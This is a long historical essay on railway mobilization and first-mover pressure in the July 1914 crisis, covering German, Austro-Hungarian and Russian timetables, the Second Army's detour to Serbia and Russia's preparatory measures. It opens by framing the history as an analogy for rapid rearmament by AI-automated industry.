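# Mobilization speed and first-mover pressure in the July 1914 crisis, and in rapid rearmament by automated industry

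## How armies mobilized by rail, and the course of the July crisis

The July crisis began with the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, at Sarajevo on 28 June 1914 and ended with Britain's declaration of war on Germany on 4 August. For most of those five weeks, governments exchanged notes and held meetings. In the last eleven days the European powers also called up their armies, and by the end five of the six great powers were at war. Each army had to gather its reservists and carry them to the frontier by railway, on timetables that staff officers had worked out in advance. Generals in several capitals warned their governments that if they delayed by days they could lose the opening battles, and perhaps the war.

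The first-mover advantage is the expected gain from mobilizing or attacking before the other side does. Historians still dispute how large it was in 1914 and how much the fear of losing it contributed to the war. The question also matters for a possible future in which automated industry, with AI and robots doing nearly all the work of production, could rebuild an arsenal in weeks. A government might then fear a rival's head start of a few days much as the general staffs did in 1914. No such industry exists yet, so the argument relies on analogy and depends on what happened in the July crisis.

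### Terms and alliances

General staffs distinguished mobilization from concentration, though ordinary speech treats them as one operation. Mobilization brings an army from peacetime to wartime strength by calling up reservists and assembling men, horses and equipment. Concentration moves the mobilized units, mostly by rail, to the area from which they will fight. *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (Stevenson, 2016) makes the same distinction. A government could order general mobilization of the whole army or partial mobilization in some military districts only. It could also take pre-mobilization measures, such as recalling men from leave or guarding railways, which made any later mobilization faster. The head start is the time between one side's start and the other's response.

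Two alliance blocs faced each other in 1914. Germany and Austria-Hungary had been allies since 1879. Italy belonged to the Triple Alliance with them but stayed neutral that year. France and Russia had formed their alliance between 1891 and 1894. Britain stood with them in the Triple Entente, without a binding promise to fight for either.

The Franco-Russian military convention could require both countries to concentrate their forces before any fighting began. According to 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (2014), they were to do so rapidly if the countries of the Triple Alliance began to mobilize. Russia was to provide at least 700,000 to 800,000 men and France 1,300,000.

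### Why the armies depended on reservists

The continental armies of 1914 were far smaller in peace than in war. A conscript typically served two or three years, went home, and remained liable to recall for many years. This gave a state a large trained army without the expense of keeping it permanently under arms. The burden was political as well as financial. As Stevenson notes, army laws were unpopular because they took sons and husbands from their families and employees from their work.

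Austria-Hungary had 415,000 men already serving, and 1.5 million more joined them on mobilization, according to Rauchensteiner (2014) in Austria-Forum's *The First World War*. Until those men arrived, the regiments lacked most of their wartime strength, and a government that called them up late risked facing a fully mobilized enemy before its own army was ready.

Railways made it practical to use armies of this size. In 1830, when the Liverpool and Manchester line opened, a British regiment travelled 34 miles by rail in two hours instead of marching for two days, according to Pratt's *The Rise of Rail-Power in War and Conquest, 1833-1914* (1915). The general staffs' most important experience with railways came forty years later, in the Franco-Prussian War. Prussia and its German allies sent thirteen corps towards the French frontier over nine railway lines and delivered nearly half a million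 men in 11 days, according to the history magazine HistoryNet.

France arguably had better railways for mobilization than Germany. Four-fifths of its network was double track, so trains could run to the frontier and back without waiting for one another in sidings. French soldiers also received their rations on board, while German trains had to stop so the men could get out for coffee and food. But French organization failed. *The Great Train Race* (Mitchell, 1992) describes a slow mobilization, massive confusion between civil and military authorities, and disorder in the rail terminals near the frontier.

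The general staffs concluded from this that peacetime planning could outweigh a better rail network, and that the army that assembled first could carry the war into the other's territory. France spent much of the 1870s rebuilding its army on the German model. According to 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (France)* (2014), it copied both the conscript army and the German staff system, the only one able to manage so many active and reserve troops. The French state also designated a network of nearly 8,000 kilometres of railway that, in Mitchell's account, also served covertly as military connections.

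Prussia's military rail transport in 1870 was less perfect than its reputation. Pratt, who wrote during the First World War and was hostile to Germany, called its perfection "one of the fictions of history". He had some grounds for this, since supplies fell behind the troops. By 1914 the timetables provided for both the men and their food.

### One corps, from the telegram to the frontier

Planners built their timetables around the army corps. According to Davie's *The tempo of operations in the summer of 1914*, a typical German corps of 1914 had 44,600 men, 16,250 horses and 2,550 vehicles.

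For such a corps, mobilization began with the general mobilization order, telegraphed at 5 p.m. on 1 August, which made 2 August the first day of mobilization. Reservists travelled to their depots, the barracks where their uniforms and weapons were stored, on normal trains if they were alone or in small groups and on extra trains if the group was larger. Major F. During, in *Strategic Movement by Rail in 1914*, an account of the deployment from 1935 or earlier, puts the number of special trains in the first two days at 700. These ran in addition to the peacetime passenger timetable, which stayed in force until midnight on the second day. During considers these two days the period of greatest strain on the railways as a whole.

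At the depot, the army processed and equipped the men it had called up. In Austria-Hungary, according to Rauchensteiner, each man showed his yellow call-up card, passed a medical examination, learned his unit, and collected clothing, equipment and a weapon before drill began. An infantry regiment could take in up to 10,000 men this way, and it held back about half of them as replacements. Horses arrived too, some with owners who had to muster alongside them, and a cavalry regiment needed about 1,150. The planners had expected 40 per cent of the *Landsturm*, a reserve that included men up to the age of 42, to enlist, but by Rauchensteiner's account 98 per cent came. The overflow slept in schools, theatres and factories, and thousands waited in the streets.

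The main German concentration started on the evening of 6 August, the fifth day of mobilization. A corps usually loaded its two divisions at the same time at separate stations, and a train left each station every two hours. The timetable left four hours of each day empty, so each division could send ten trains a day and the corps twenty. Since an active corps filled about 140 trains, loading it took seven days. Advance parties went first. Engineers, supply detachments, cavalry and headquarters followed, then infantry and field guns mixed together, and finally the heavier artillery and the supply columns.

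Horses account for much of this bulk. *Railroads During Mobilization-5*, part of a web history of the German army of 1914, lists 6,010 railway wagons for a corps. Of these, 2,960 carried horses and only 965 carried the rank and file. The rest were flat wagons for guns and carts, and passenger cars for officers.

Units of three corps from Pomerania and Silesia, in eastern Germany, spent up to four days on their trains before reaching the western border. The troops then often had to march another 50 kilometres or more to their assembly areas. According to Major During's dates, the fighting troops and the first part of their supply services had all left their trains by 14 August, the thirteenth day of mobilization, and the remaining services by 17 August.

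### What limited the speed

These times depended on how many trains a line could carry in a day and how quickly the stations at the far end could unload them. Faster locomotives would have done little to shorten the times.

The German military timetable assumed a standard train of 110 axles and 600 tons, with up to 40 men or eight horses to a wagon. *Railroads During Mobilization-4*, from the same web history, gives an interval between trains of 20 minutes on double track and 40 minutes on single track, where empty trains had to return on the same rails. With four hours of each day left free, those intervals allow 60 trains a day on a double line and 30 on a single one. In practice, planners generally kept to a maximum of 50 trains a day in each direction on a double line, though one double-track bridge at Cologne carried 60. The roughly 34 corps in the western deployment shared thirteen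 double-track lines, which together carried 660 trains a day, or about 50 per line.

These were large improvements on the previous generation. A September 1914 newspaper article in New Zealand's archive Papers Past repeats an older rule of thumb of twelve trains a day on a single line and eighteen on a double one. A German colonel had advised counting on only eight and twelve, based on the experience of 1870–71. At the higher rates, a corps needed seven days just to depart on a double line. It could have marched about 90 miles in that time, so the railway saved time only over longer distances. At fifty trains a day, a corps with a double line to itself could depart in under three days.

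Russian lines could carry fewer trains, 14 a day on single track and 32 on double, according to paulham in *War by train timetable*. Only 27 per cent of them were double track, compared with 38 per cent in Germany and 43 per cent in France.

A timetable this dense also requires trains to move at the same speed, since a fast train soon catches a slow one ahead. German trains averaged 30 kilometres an hour on main lines, which left some margin for breakdowns. The Austro-Hungarian army limited every train to 18 kilometres an hour, the speed that the weakest locomotives and oldest brakes could handle. Rauchensteiner compares this to a bicycle ride. Compulsory stops for food and water, averaging six hours, slowed the trains further. The headquarters of one Austro-Hungarian army took forty hours to get from Vienna to the Przemyśl region, three times as long as under the peacetime timetable.

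Unloading was the last bottleneck. A military train that cannot unload blocks the one behind it, and horses, guns and wagons need better facilities than a minor country station has. When Austria-Hungary moved its unloading area in Galicia, its province on the Russian border, it had to use small stations with platforms too short for fifty-carriage trains, so crews had to shunt the trains back and forth to empty them. Galicia's railways were also single track in their final stretches. According to Rauchensteiner, Austria-Hungary ran a total of 153 trains a day to its Russian front, while Russia ran 260 or more to the same theatre.

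### Why a running schedule was hard to halt or redirect

Each German movement plan had two versions, which the railway section of the General Staff revised every year. One, for railway officials, listed the units, rolling stock and times for each section of line. The other, for commanders, assigned their units to trains and gave the places for boarding, unloading and watering the animals. To send a corps somewhere else, the staff had to rewrite both versions for that corps and for others, because its trains shared track with theirs and the wagons that took one battalion to the frontier had to return for the next.

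The railways also had to move their own equipment. Major During reports that in Germany they shifted 530 locomotives between districts in the first four days, and needed 173 trains between the third and ninth days to send empty wagons to the eastern districts that lacked them. Food and fodder had to be waiting along the planned routes. Stopping halfway would have left a corps with its cavalry at the frontier, some of its infantry on the railway and its supply columns still at home, less able to fight than before it started.

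Redirecting the army was difficult but possible, and it soon became easier. From the tenth day the German railways began holding back empty trains returning from the frontier, and by 21 August they had enough in reserve to move seven corps. Redirection was hardest during the first ten days or so, when a government might still have wanted it.

When Austria-Hungary's chief of staff asked for general mobilization on 30 July, the railway office needed 24 hours, by Rauchensteiner's account, to work out the consequences and redirect an army already bound for Serbia. On 1 August Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, told Kaiser Wilhelm II that redirecting the western deployment to the east would produce an "unorganized mass of armed men" without proper food and supplies. *Railroads During Mobilization-5* repeats his warning without questioning it, but Moltke was defending his own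 plan, and later writers have doubted that the railways were as inflexible as he claimed.

### How long each army expected to need

Staffs judged their own speed against their opponents'. *1914 French mobilization* gives a French programme of 17 days, from 2 to 18 August. HuffPost's *The lamps are going out all over Europe* puts France at best two to three days behind Germany, because French reservists typically lived further from their muster stations and had to travel by rail twice, first to collect their weapons and then to reach the front. The Lonsdale Battalion's *The Great War*, an older general history, also includes an estimate for Russia by French military observers.

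| Power | Days from the start of mobilization | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12 (against Russia) | 1914-1918-online |
| Germany | 13 for fighting troops, 16 with all services (in the west, as carried out) | Major During |
| France | 17 | *1914 French mobilization* |
| Austria-Hungary | 16 (against Russia) | 1914-1918-online |
| Austria-Hungary | 15 to 18 | Rauchensteiner |
| Russia | 16 to 18 (calculated in 1911); 13 to 15 (calculated in 1913) | 1914-1918-online |
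| Russia | 18 to 25 (French observers) | The Lonsdale Battalion |
| Russia, troops from the Caucasus and Turkestan | up to 40 | 1914-1918-online |

These numbers do not all measure the same thing. The German figures for the west record when trains had finished unloading. The Russian General Staff's figure of 13 to 15 days is close to the German one, but it is better read as the time to a first offensive than as the time to a complete army, because Russian plans from 1912 onwards had units advance to the western borders and attack without waiting for general mobilization to finish. This would also help explain why the French observers' range is longer. Even so, German intelligence had put Russian mobilization at thirty days as recently as 1906. On any of these figures, the gaps between the main armies' mobilization times in 1914 were at most about two weeks.

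### Preemptive and preventive war

Two different fears can lead a government to attack first. A government starts a preemptive war because it believes the other side is about to attack or mobilize, and it wants the head start. It starts a preventive war because it expects the balance of power to shift against it over years, though the opponent may have no plans to attack.

Preventive reasoning appeared early in the crisis. At a council of ministers on 7 July, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, wanted a timely reckoning with Serbia to stop a process already under way, something "which we would not be able to do later" (quoted in Mombauer, *July Crisis 1914*, 1914-1918-online). No army was then mobilizing against Austria-Hungary. Train schedules and readiness times matter chiefly to preemption, since a three-day lead means little to a government worried about the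 balance of power in three years. But the two motives can operate together, because a government that already thinks war is better now than later has less reason to wait when its neighbour starts calling up men.

### Timeline, 28 June to 4 August 1914

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 June | Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, kills Franz Ferdinand and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo. |
| 5–6 July | Germany promises Austria-Hungary its full support. |
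| 7 July | Austro-Hungarian ministers agree to provoke a war with Serbia by means of an ultimatum. |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary delivers the ultimatum at 6 p.m., with a limit of 48 hours. |
| 24 July | Russian ministers decide to seek the Tsar's permission for a mobilization. |
| 25 July | Serbia orders mobilization and accepts most of the demands. Austria-Hungary breaks off relations and orders partial mobilization against Serbia, to begin on 28 July. |
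| 26 July | Russia begins its "period preparatory to war", a set of pre-mobilization measures. |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. |
| 29 July | Austro-Hungarian guns shell Belgrade. Russia orders partial mobilization, in four military districts. |
| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilization, to begin on 31 July. France sends covering troops towards the frontier but keeps them ten kilometres short of it. |
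| 31 July | Germany issues its "war imminent" warning order and sends ultimatums to Russia and France. Austria-Hungary orders general mobilization, with 4 August as the first day against Russia. Belgium orders mobilization. |
| 1 August | France and Germany order general mobilization within about an hour of each other, both to begin on 2 August. Germany declares war on Russia. |
| 2 August | German troops occupy Luxembourg. Germany demands passage through Belgium. Britain completes the mobilization of its fleet. |
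| 3 August | Germany declares war on France. |
| 4 August | German troops invade Belgium. Britain orders its army to mobilize and declares war on Germany. |

Histories of the crisis sometimes give different dates for the same step, usually because some use the word "mobilization" loosely. Mombauer describes the Russian measures of 25 and 26 July as a partial mobilization of four districts, but they belonged to a preparatory period with its own regulation, which the Tsar had approved in March 1913. The order for partial mobilization followed only on 29 July. Rauchensteiner dates Germany's full mobilization to 31 July, but that was the day of the warning order, and the order for general mobilization came at 5 p.m. on 1 August. An error of even a day or two can change which government appears to have moved first.

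## Austria-Hungary: one army, two possible fronts

Austria-Hungary was the first great power to order mobilization in July 1914, initially only against Serbia. When the government extended the order to the whole army on 31 July, some units, most of them from the Second Army, were already on trains heading south, away from the Russian front. The Second Army went on to the Serbian border, fought there briefly, and reached the Russian front only after the main battles had begun. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the chief of the General Staff, later blamed the railway timetable, but the evidence only partly supports him.

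### The three groups

Günther Kronenbitter's article on Austro-Hungarian war planning in 1914-1918-online describes the empire's strategic position as the least favourable of any great power. Russia, Serbia and Montenegro were hostile, and Italy and Romania were largely nominal allies. Conrad's staff drew up separate plans for war against Italy (Case I), Russia (Case R), Serbia (Case B, for the Balkans), and Russia and Serbia together (Case R+B). The field army had about 48 infantry divisions of some 20,000 men each, too few to be strong on every front. Conrad therefore divided it into three groups and left one group's destination open.

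| Group | Armies | Infantry divisions | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Staffel ("A echelon") | First, Third, Fourth | 28 | Galicia, against Russia |
| B-Staffel ("B echelon") | Second | 12 | Serbia if Russia stayed out, Galicia if Russia came in |
| Minimalgruppe Balkan ("minimal group") | Fifth, Sixth | 8 | The Serbian and Montenegrin borders |

In a war against Serbia alone, this gave Conrad 20 divisions for an attack. In a war against both Serbia and Russia, it gave him 40 in Galicia and eight to hold the southern border. The difficult case was a war that began against Serbia and spread to Russia a few days later, because B-Staffel might already have left for the Serbian front.

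Conrad thought he had allowed for this. According to Rauchensteiner, he reported to Emperor Franz Joseph on 2 April 1914 that B-Staffel should ideally turn north before the fifth day of mobilization against Serbia, and at the latest before the sixteenth. Richard Lein, in a chapter of *1914*, edited by Bischof, Karlhofer and Williamson (2014), writes that the General Staff's railway bureau had assured Conrad it could change plans within the first fifteen days without causing delays. But Rauchensteiner writes that the bureau raised objections, which Conrad ignored. Either way, Conrad went into July believing he had about two weeks to choose. Lein adds that neither Conrad nor the bureau had considered having to carry out two deployment plans at once.

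The timetable was also out of date. According to Rauchensteiner, it dated from 1908, and the staff had since adjusted it but never rewritten it. Colonel Alfred Redl, a General Staff officer exposed as a Russian spy in 1913, had passed on at least parts of the mobilization plans and killed himself before anyone could question him. Conrad responded by moving the Galician deployment further west in the spring of 1914, but the railway bureau did not have time to work all the changes into the timetable before the war.

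### What the two allied staffs knew of each other

Germany planned to defeat France first, so Austria-Hungary would have to face most of the Russian army alone for several weeks. Conrad's predecessor had objected to this so strongly that high-level contact between the two staffs almost stopped. Conrad resumed contact in 1909, but he and Moltke, his German counterpart, never signed an agreement.

Moltke and Conrad last discussed the matter before the war on 12 May 1914 at Karlsbad, where Moltke was taking a cure. According to *On the edge of the precipice of war* (Skřivan, 2014), Moltke hoped to finish with France within six weeks of the start of operations, or at least to be able to move his main forces east by then. Conrad also believed that German troops in East Prussia would help him by attacking southwards into Russian Poland. German historians denied that Moltke had promised this, and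 Lein finds no written evidence that could settle the question.

Rauchensteiner writes that Vienna knew less about how the German army would organize for war than about Austria-Hungary's own likely enemies. The two staffs also had different wars in mind. Since 1909 the Germans had assumed that Russia would intervene in any war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. If they were right, the war planned for in Case B would never take place, and every division sent south under it would be missing in Galicia. Moltke did not keep in touch with Conrad's staff during the July crisis, and he pressed this point only once the trains were running.

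### From Sarajevo to the declaration of war

Conrad told Foreign Minister Berchtold on 29 June that he wanted to attack at once, and the war minister, Alexander von Krobatin, agreed with him. István Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, urged patience and told the Emperor on 1 July that it would be wrong to use the murder to settle accounts with Serbia. The decision did not rest with the generals. Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, finds that no more than eight to ten people made it, led by Berchtold and a group of younger officials in his ministry.

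Austria-Hungary also had practical reasons to delay. It had paid for two mobilizations in quick succession during the Balkan crises, and according to Rauchensteiner, the government concluded that it should mobilize only when war was imminent. Some serving soldiers were away on harvest leave. Berchtold's ultimatum reached Belgrade on 23 July, nearly four weeks after the assassination.

Even then the army did not hurry. Rauchensteiner dates the Emperor's mobilization order to 26 July, a day later than other accounts do. Because it was a Sunday and some regional post offices were partly unstaffed, the authorities held the alert back until Monday. This delay suggests that the government did not believe it was in a race.

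Austria-Hungary declared war earlier than its army wanted. Stephen Yellin, writing on the blog site Daily Kos, recounts a conversation of 26 July in which Berchtold asked Conrad when he would like war declared. Conrad said only when operations could begin, on about 12 August, and Berchtold replied that the diplomatic situation would not hold that long. A blog is a weak source for such an exchange, but Yellin's account agrees with Rauchensteiner, who mentions that the army asked for another 14 days and explains why Berchtold refused to wait. Serbia had accepted most of the ultimatum, other powers might now offer to mediate, and Berchtold wanted to present them with an accomplished fact.

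Berchtold's draft of the declaration of war cited a Serbian attack on Austro-Hungarian soldiers near Temes Kubin, on the Danube. He removed the passage because of doubts about the report, as Kronenbitter recounts in his chapter in Bischof and colleagues. Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July, about two weeks before it could attack in strength.

### Why B-Staffel went south

For the war with Serbia, Conrad mobilized Minimalgruppe Balkan and B-Staffel, 20 infantry divisions in all. He added III Corps from Graz, partly because he feared that Czech units might mutiny and he distrusted Italy. Half of the empire's sixteen corps were now assembling for the smaller of its two possible wars.

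By 31 July Russia had ordered general mobilization, and the German staff was pressing Conrad to treat the Balkans as a secondary front. He ordered A-Staffel to mobilize for Galicia and asked whether B-Staffel could stop and turn north. Colonel Johann Straub, the head of the railway office, advised against it. By Rauchensteiner's account, Straub's office gave these reasons:

- The network could not cope if the army broke off the Balkan deployment and suddenly changed the Second Army's direction.
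- Sending the troops still waiting at home straight to Galicia would split their formations, with one regiment of a brigade arriving in Serbia while the other travelled north. Only parts of two divisions could go directly.
- Turning round would bring no benefit, because the Second Army would reach Galicia on time even by way of the Balkans.

The last argument made the detour look harmless. A-Staffel needed the lines to Galicia first, so B-Staffel could wait its turn just as well on the Danube as in its barracks, and its presence there might frighten the Serbs.

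Conrad accepted the advice. General Eduard von Böhm-Ermolli, commander of the Second Army, learned to his surprise on 31 July that his troops would continue to Syrmia, the district north of the river Sava facing Serbia. Only III Corps and parts of IX Corps went directly to Galicia.

Conrad's orders kept changing over the following week. According to Rauchensteiner, he gave the Serbian transports priority on 31 July, then wanted on 1 August to redirect the whole Second Army and parts of the Fifth and Sixth as well. On 6 August the high command told Oskar Potiorek, the commander in the Balkans, that he would definitely lose the Second Army but could use it until it left, provided it did not cross the Danube. Potiorek and Böhm-Ermolli settled on a demonstration across the Sava at Šabac. On 12 August the Second Army was supporting an offensive when it was supposed to be waiting for its trains.

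### What the detour cost

The Second Army then travelled north through Hungary and over the Carpathians. According to Lein, most of it was not due in Galicia before the beginning of September. Conrad attacked without it. His First and Fourth Armies advanced into Russian Poland and won battles at Kraśnik and Komarów between 23 August and 1 September. Further east, the Third Army ran into two Russian armies and retreated on 30 August, abandoning Lemberg (now Lviv), the capital of Galicia. The parts of the Second Army that had arrived joined an unsuccessful attempt to retake the city. On 11 September Conrad ordered a general retreat. In less than a month of fighting on this front, his forces had lost about 350,000 men killed, wounded or captured.

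It is hard to say how much of this the detour caused. Lein thinks the defeat would most likely have happened even if the Second Army had arrived on time. Conrad had meant it for the left wing, in the north-west, where it could not have helped the Third Army east of Lemberg. (It eventually arrived on the right wing, because the railway schedule predated the new plan.) Lein puts more blame on poor reconnaissance, an unrealistic battle plan, and infantry attacks without covering fire. But in his own account the decisive blow in September fell further west, on an isolated First Army, and twelve more divisions on the left wing would have been close by. Kronenbitter, writing in 1914-1918-online, is more cautious and concludes that B-Staffel had too little time to make a difference in Serbia and reached Galicia too late to shift the balance there.

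### Could the trains have turned north?

Very few trains had left when Conrad asked his question. Rauchensteiner counts 31 departures for the Balkans on 30 July and 42 the next day. He equates these with roughly four divisions, which looks too high, since a German corps of two divisions filled about 140 trains. Even by his estimate, most of B-Staffel was still at home. If 28 July was the first day of mobilization, 31 July was the fourth, so Conrad asked within the period he had described to the Emperor as the most favourable.

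Rauchensteiner accepts that regiments already on trains could not go back to barracks and start again, because this made no sense for the railways and would have been awkward in towns that had just sent their men off with flowers and brass bands. But he is certain that the staff could have halted and redirected transports, and that this would have made the army ready against Russia at least a week earlier, though nobody, least of all the railway office, recommended it.

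Lein is more willing to believe that the timetable left no way out by 31 July, and he partly blames the railway bureau for making it so inflexible. He thinks Conrad's main mistake was the decision of 25 July, when Conrad could have called up Minimalgruppe Balkan alone and held B-Staffel back until Russia's position was clear. Conrad's defence that nobody could have foreseen Russian intervention is hard to accept, because his ally had been expecting it for five years.

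A better explanation is that Conrad wanted his Serbian campaign. According to 1914-1918-online's *Conrad von Hötzendorf, Franz Xaver Josef Graf*, he had planned to finish the war in the Balkans and so deter Russia from intervening. On 31 July he still hoped to beat Serbia quickly enough to free troops for Galicia in time, and he knew that the Emperor wanted Serbia dealt with first. Straub's advice let him put off giving up the campaign. Kronenbitter attributes the late turn to Galicia mainly to political considerations, but also to rigid transport schedules. The historian Norman Stone likewise blamed Conrad's choices and cautious railway planning, alongside the technical limits.

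The purely technical explanation also comes from interested parties. Conrad put it forward after the war, and the Vienna War Archive, staffed largely by former officers of his army, supported him. Lein regards the archive's official history as an obvious attempt to disguise Conrad's responsibility on this point.

### Which race Vienna was in

Austria-Hungary had a reason to hurry against Russia. It planned to attack before the larger Russian army had assembled, and Russian railway building had cut the time available by at least a third. If Conrad had been acting mainly on the fear of losing this head start, he would have kept B-Staffel at home or sent it north from the beginning. He sent it to Serbia, so that fear does not explain his decision.

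Nor does it explain the choice of war with Serbia. Historians report political motives. Berchtold felt humiliated by the failure of his Balkan policy and did not want to look weak again. Skřivan describes a "now or never" mood in Vienna, and Moltke had told Conrad in May that waiting reduced their chances, which is preventive reasoning. In the last week of July, Berchtold was trying to beat only a diplomatic deadline, the arrival of an offer to mediate.

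War planning did close off one possible compromise. Late in the crisis the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, urged Vienna to halt in Belgrade and negotiate from there. Belgrade, the Serbian capital, lay directly across the river from Austro-Hungarian territory, but Conrad's main attack was to come through the mountains from Bosnia and would reach the city only after taking large parts of Serbia. Yet on 6 August Potiorek proposed to take Belgrade within four days. Böhm-Ermolli objected that capturing the city and then abandoning it when his army left for Russia would make a bad impression, but he did not call the plan impossible.

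## Russia: from secret preparations to general mobilization

Conrad's campaign against Serbia made sense only if Russia stayed out or came in late. Russian ministers met on 24 July, the day after Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum. Two days later the Russian army was preparing for war along its whole western border, including the border with Germany. On 30 July Russia became the first great power to order general mobilization.

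Historians still disagree about the days between Russia's secret preparations and its general mobilization. Some think the early Russian measures alarmed Germany and did much to turn a Balkan war into a European one. Others think they were sensible precautions for an army that was slow to mobilize. Much of the answer depends on what half a dozen men in St Petersburg knew and expected, and much of the evidence comes from memoirs they wrote in exile.

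### Mobilization and war, 1892 to 1912

The Russian and French staffs had faced the question of what mobilization meant when they drafted their convention in 1892. According to the history site Roads to the Great War (2018), Generals Nikolai Obruchev and Raoul de Boisdeffre opened the talks after meeting by chance on the Riviera, and won over the Tsar and the French cabinet despite diplomats' reservations. Some in the French military also had doubts, and a French Ministry of Defence history of the alliance mentions fears that it would drag France into a war between Austria-Hungary and Russia. The two generals initialled the text on 17 August.

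The next day Boisdeffre had an audience with Tsar Alexander III. According to his report to Paris, he told the Tsar that to mobilize was to declare war, because it obliged one's neighbour to do the same. A state that did not respond when a million men mobilized on its frontier, he said, was like a man who leaves his pistol in his pocket while his neighbour puts a gun to his head. Alexander replied that he understood it the same way. Boisdeffre is the only source for this exchange, and he wanted a Russian promise to move at once. But Obruchev had made a similar argument in a memorandum for Russia's ministers that year, so the idea was not only French.

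This early exchange counts against a claim in *The Signaling Function of Nuclear Deterrence and Some Non-Obvious Historical Parallels* (Krivopalov, 2026). Krivopalov quotes the Soviet marshal Boris Shaposhnikov, who wrote in 1929 that "Mobilization is war, and cannot be thought of otherwise", and claims that nobody before 1914 would have understood the remark. The men who made the alliance plainly understood that mobilization meant war, but they had not worked out how Russia should respond if Austria-Hungary attacked only Serbia. In that case Russia had little military need to hurry, because the campaign would draw Austrian troops away from the Russian border.

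In a document of November 1912, at the height of the Balkan crisis, the Russian staff recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to "lull to sleep as much as possible the enemy's fears", so that the army could complete its concentration before the fighting began. Marc Trachtenberg cites the passage in his essay for *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a forum of historians and political scientists. He thinks it shows why Russia kept its preparations secret in 1914: the further they went before Germany responded, the smaller Germany's chance of beating France first.

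German forces captured the document during the war. German writers published it in 1919 and 1924, when Germany was disputing the charge of war guilt, so they had every reason to pick out the most damaging sentence. Historians of different views have nonetheless accepted the text, and it is good evidence of how some staff officers thought. It is weaker evidence about July 1914, because it dates from an earlier crisis and does not show what the foreign minister or the Tsar intended.

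### The meetings of 24 and 25 July

Sergei Sazonov, the foreign minister, took the ultimatum to the Council of Ministers on the afternoon of 24 July. Alexander Krivoshein, the agriculture minister and the most influential member of the cabinet, wanted to show Germany that Russia had made its last concession. Russia had backed down in 1909 over the Austrian annexation of Bosnia, a defeat that Russians compared to Japan's destruction of their fleet at Tsushima. The ministers agreed that Russia had a duty to stand by Serbia even if that meant war.

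They were more cautious about the means. They decided to advise Serbia not to resist an Austrian invasion and to entrust its fate to the great powers. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, called this an "abdication" when he heard of it. The ministers also resolved to ask the Tsar for permission to mobilize the fleets and four military districts, Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan, if events required it. None of the four districts bordered Germany, since the ministers wanted to put pressure on Vienna without threatening Berlin.

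Tsar Nicholas II approved this in principle the next day, at a meeting outside the capital. He did not yet order mobilization, but he put into force the Period Preparatory to War, a set of pre-mobilization measures that the army had never used before. These measures applied to far more than the four districts.

### The Period Preparatory to War

A commission from several ministries, led by General Alexander Lukomsky of the General Staff, had drafted the regulation for this period by May 1912. According to 1914-1918-online, the ministers of war, the navy and foreign affairs first had to agree that war was inevitable before the period could begin. An emergency cabinet meeting then examined their decision, and the Tsar gave the final approval. The ministers cannot have taken the first condition literally in July 1914, because on 27 July Sazonov was still telling the German ambassador that the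 powers should "build a golden bridge for Austria". The regulation's preamble was looser and referred only to the diplomatic tension that comes before a war.

Krivopalov traces the regime to November and December 1912, when Austrian preparations near the Russian border looked like a hidden partial mobilization. The crisis probably helps explain why the Tsar signed the regulation in March 1913, but the idea was older, since the commission had finished its draft before the crisis began.

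Under the regulation, the army could recall men from leave and bring troops back from summer camps to their garrisons. A regiment still at camp when the mobilization order came would have to travel home before it could equip its reservists. The army could also guard railways and bridges, speed up track repairs, check its stores and ready the frontier fortresses for war. Commanders could post covering troops near the border and call up some local reservists under the guise of training.

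The General Staff sent its instructions in a series of telegrams between 4 p.m. on 25 July and 3.26 a.m. on 26 July, according to *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984). Maurice Paléologue, the French ambassador, reported on the 26th that the Warsaw, Vilna and St Petersburg districts were "secretly making preparations". All three would face Germany in a war, so the army was also preparing on the German side while Russian diplomats spoke of measures against Austria-Hungary.

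According to Tarasov (2023), in *Мобилизация как провокация* ("Mobilization as provocation"), the historians Anthony Heywood and Bruce Menning found that the decisions of 24 and 25 July covered readiness measures short of mobilization. They looked for troop movements in those two days and found no orders to move units towards the border and no such movements by rail. Their findings refute the charge that Russia secretly mobilized on 25 July, but are weaker evidence about the next four days, when the measures continued and the crisis got worse.

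### Why the staff feared a partial mobilization

Nikolai Yanushkevich had been chief of the General Staff for less than five months when, on 24 July, he told General Sergei Dobrorolsky, the head of the mobilization section, to prepare a mobilization against Austria-Hungary alone. By his own account, Dobrorolsky objected. Yuri Danilov, the quartermaster-general and a leading author of the war plan, was away in the Caucasus and also objected when he returned.

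The difficulty began with the staff's planning. The staff expected to fight both Germany and Austria-Hungary, and had no deployment plan for a war with Austria-Hungary alone. Mobilization Schedule 19 of 1912, whose main proposals the next schedule repeated, provided for two cases. If Germany attacked France first, Russia would send four armies against Austria-Hungary and two against Germany. If Germany attacked Russia first, one of the four would go to the German front instead.

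The four armies in the first case were to assemble on a line from Ivangorod through Lublin and Kholm to Dubno and Proskurov. The western end of that line lay in the Warsaw military district, which covered most of Russian Poland and bordered Germany and Austria-Hungary. Russia could not mobilize the district without alarming Germany. If Russia left it out, the army would lose part of the ground from which it meant to attack Galicia, and the region that Conrad planned to invade would be unready.

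The districts also depended on one another. Some corps drew reservists from a neighbouring district as well as their own, so calling up one district and not the next would leave gaps in units on both sides of the boundary. The railways crossed the boundaries too, and a partial mobilization would move thirteen corps using wagons and line capacity that the general timetable assigned to other troops. If a general order followed a few days later, the staff would have to begin that timetable with trains and men already in the wrong places. Straub's railway office in Vienna raised much the same objection to turning the Second Army round.

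Ambassador Paléologue wrote that on the night of 29 July he asked Nikolai Basily, a Russian foreign ministry official, whether Russia could limit itself to a partial mobilization for the time being. In this account, excerpted in *Russian mobilization*, Basily answered that a council of senior officers had just ruled this out, because it would dislocate "the entire machinery of general mobilization" and leave Russia unable to defend its frontier with Germany if Germany came to its ally's help.

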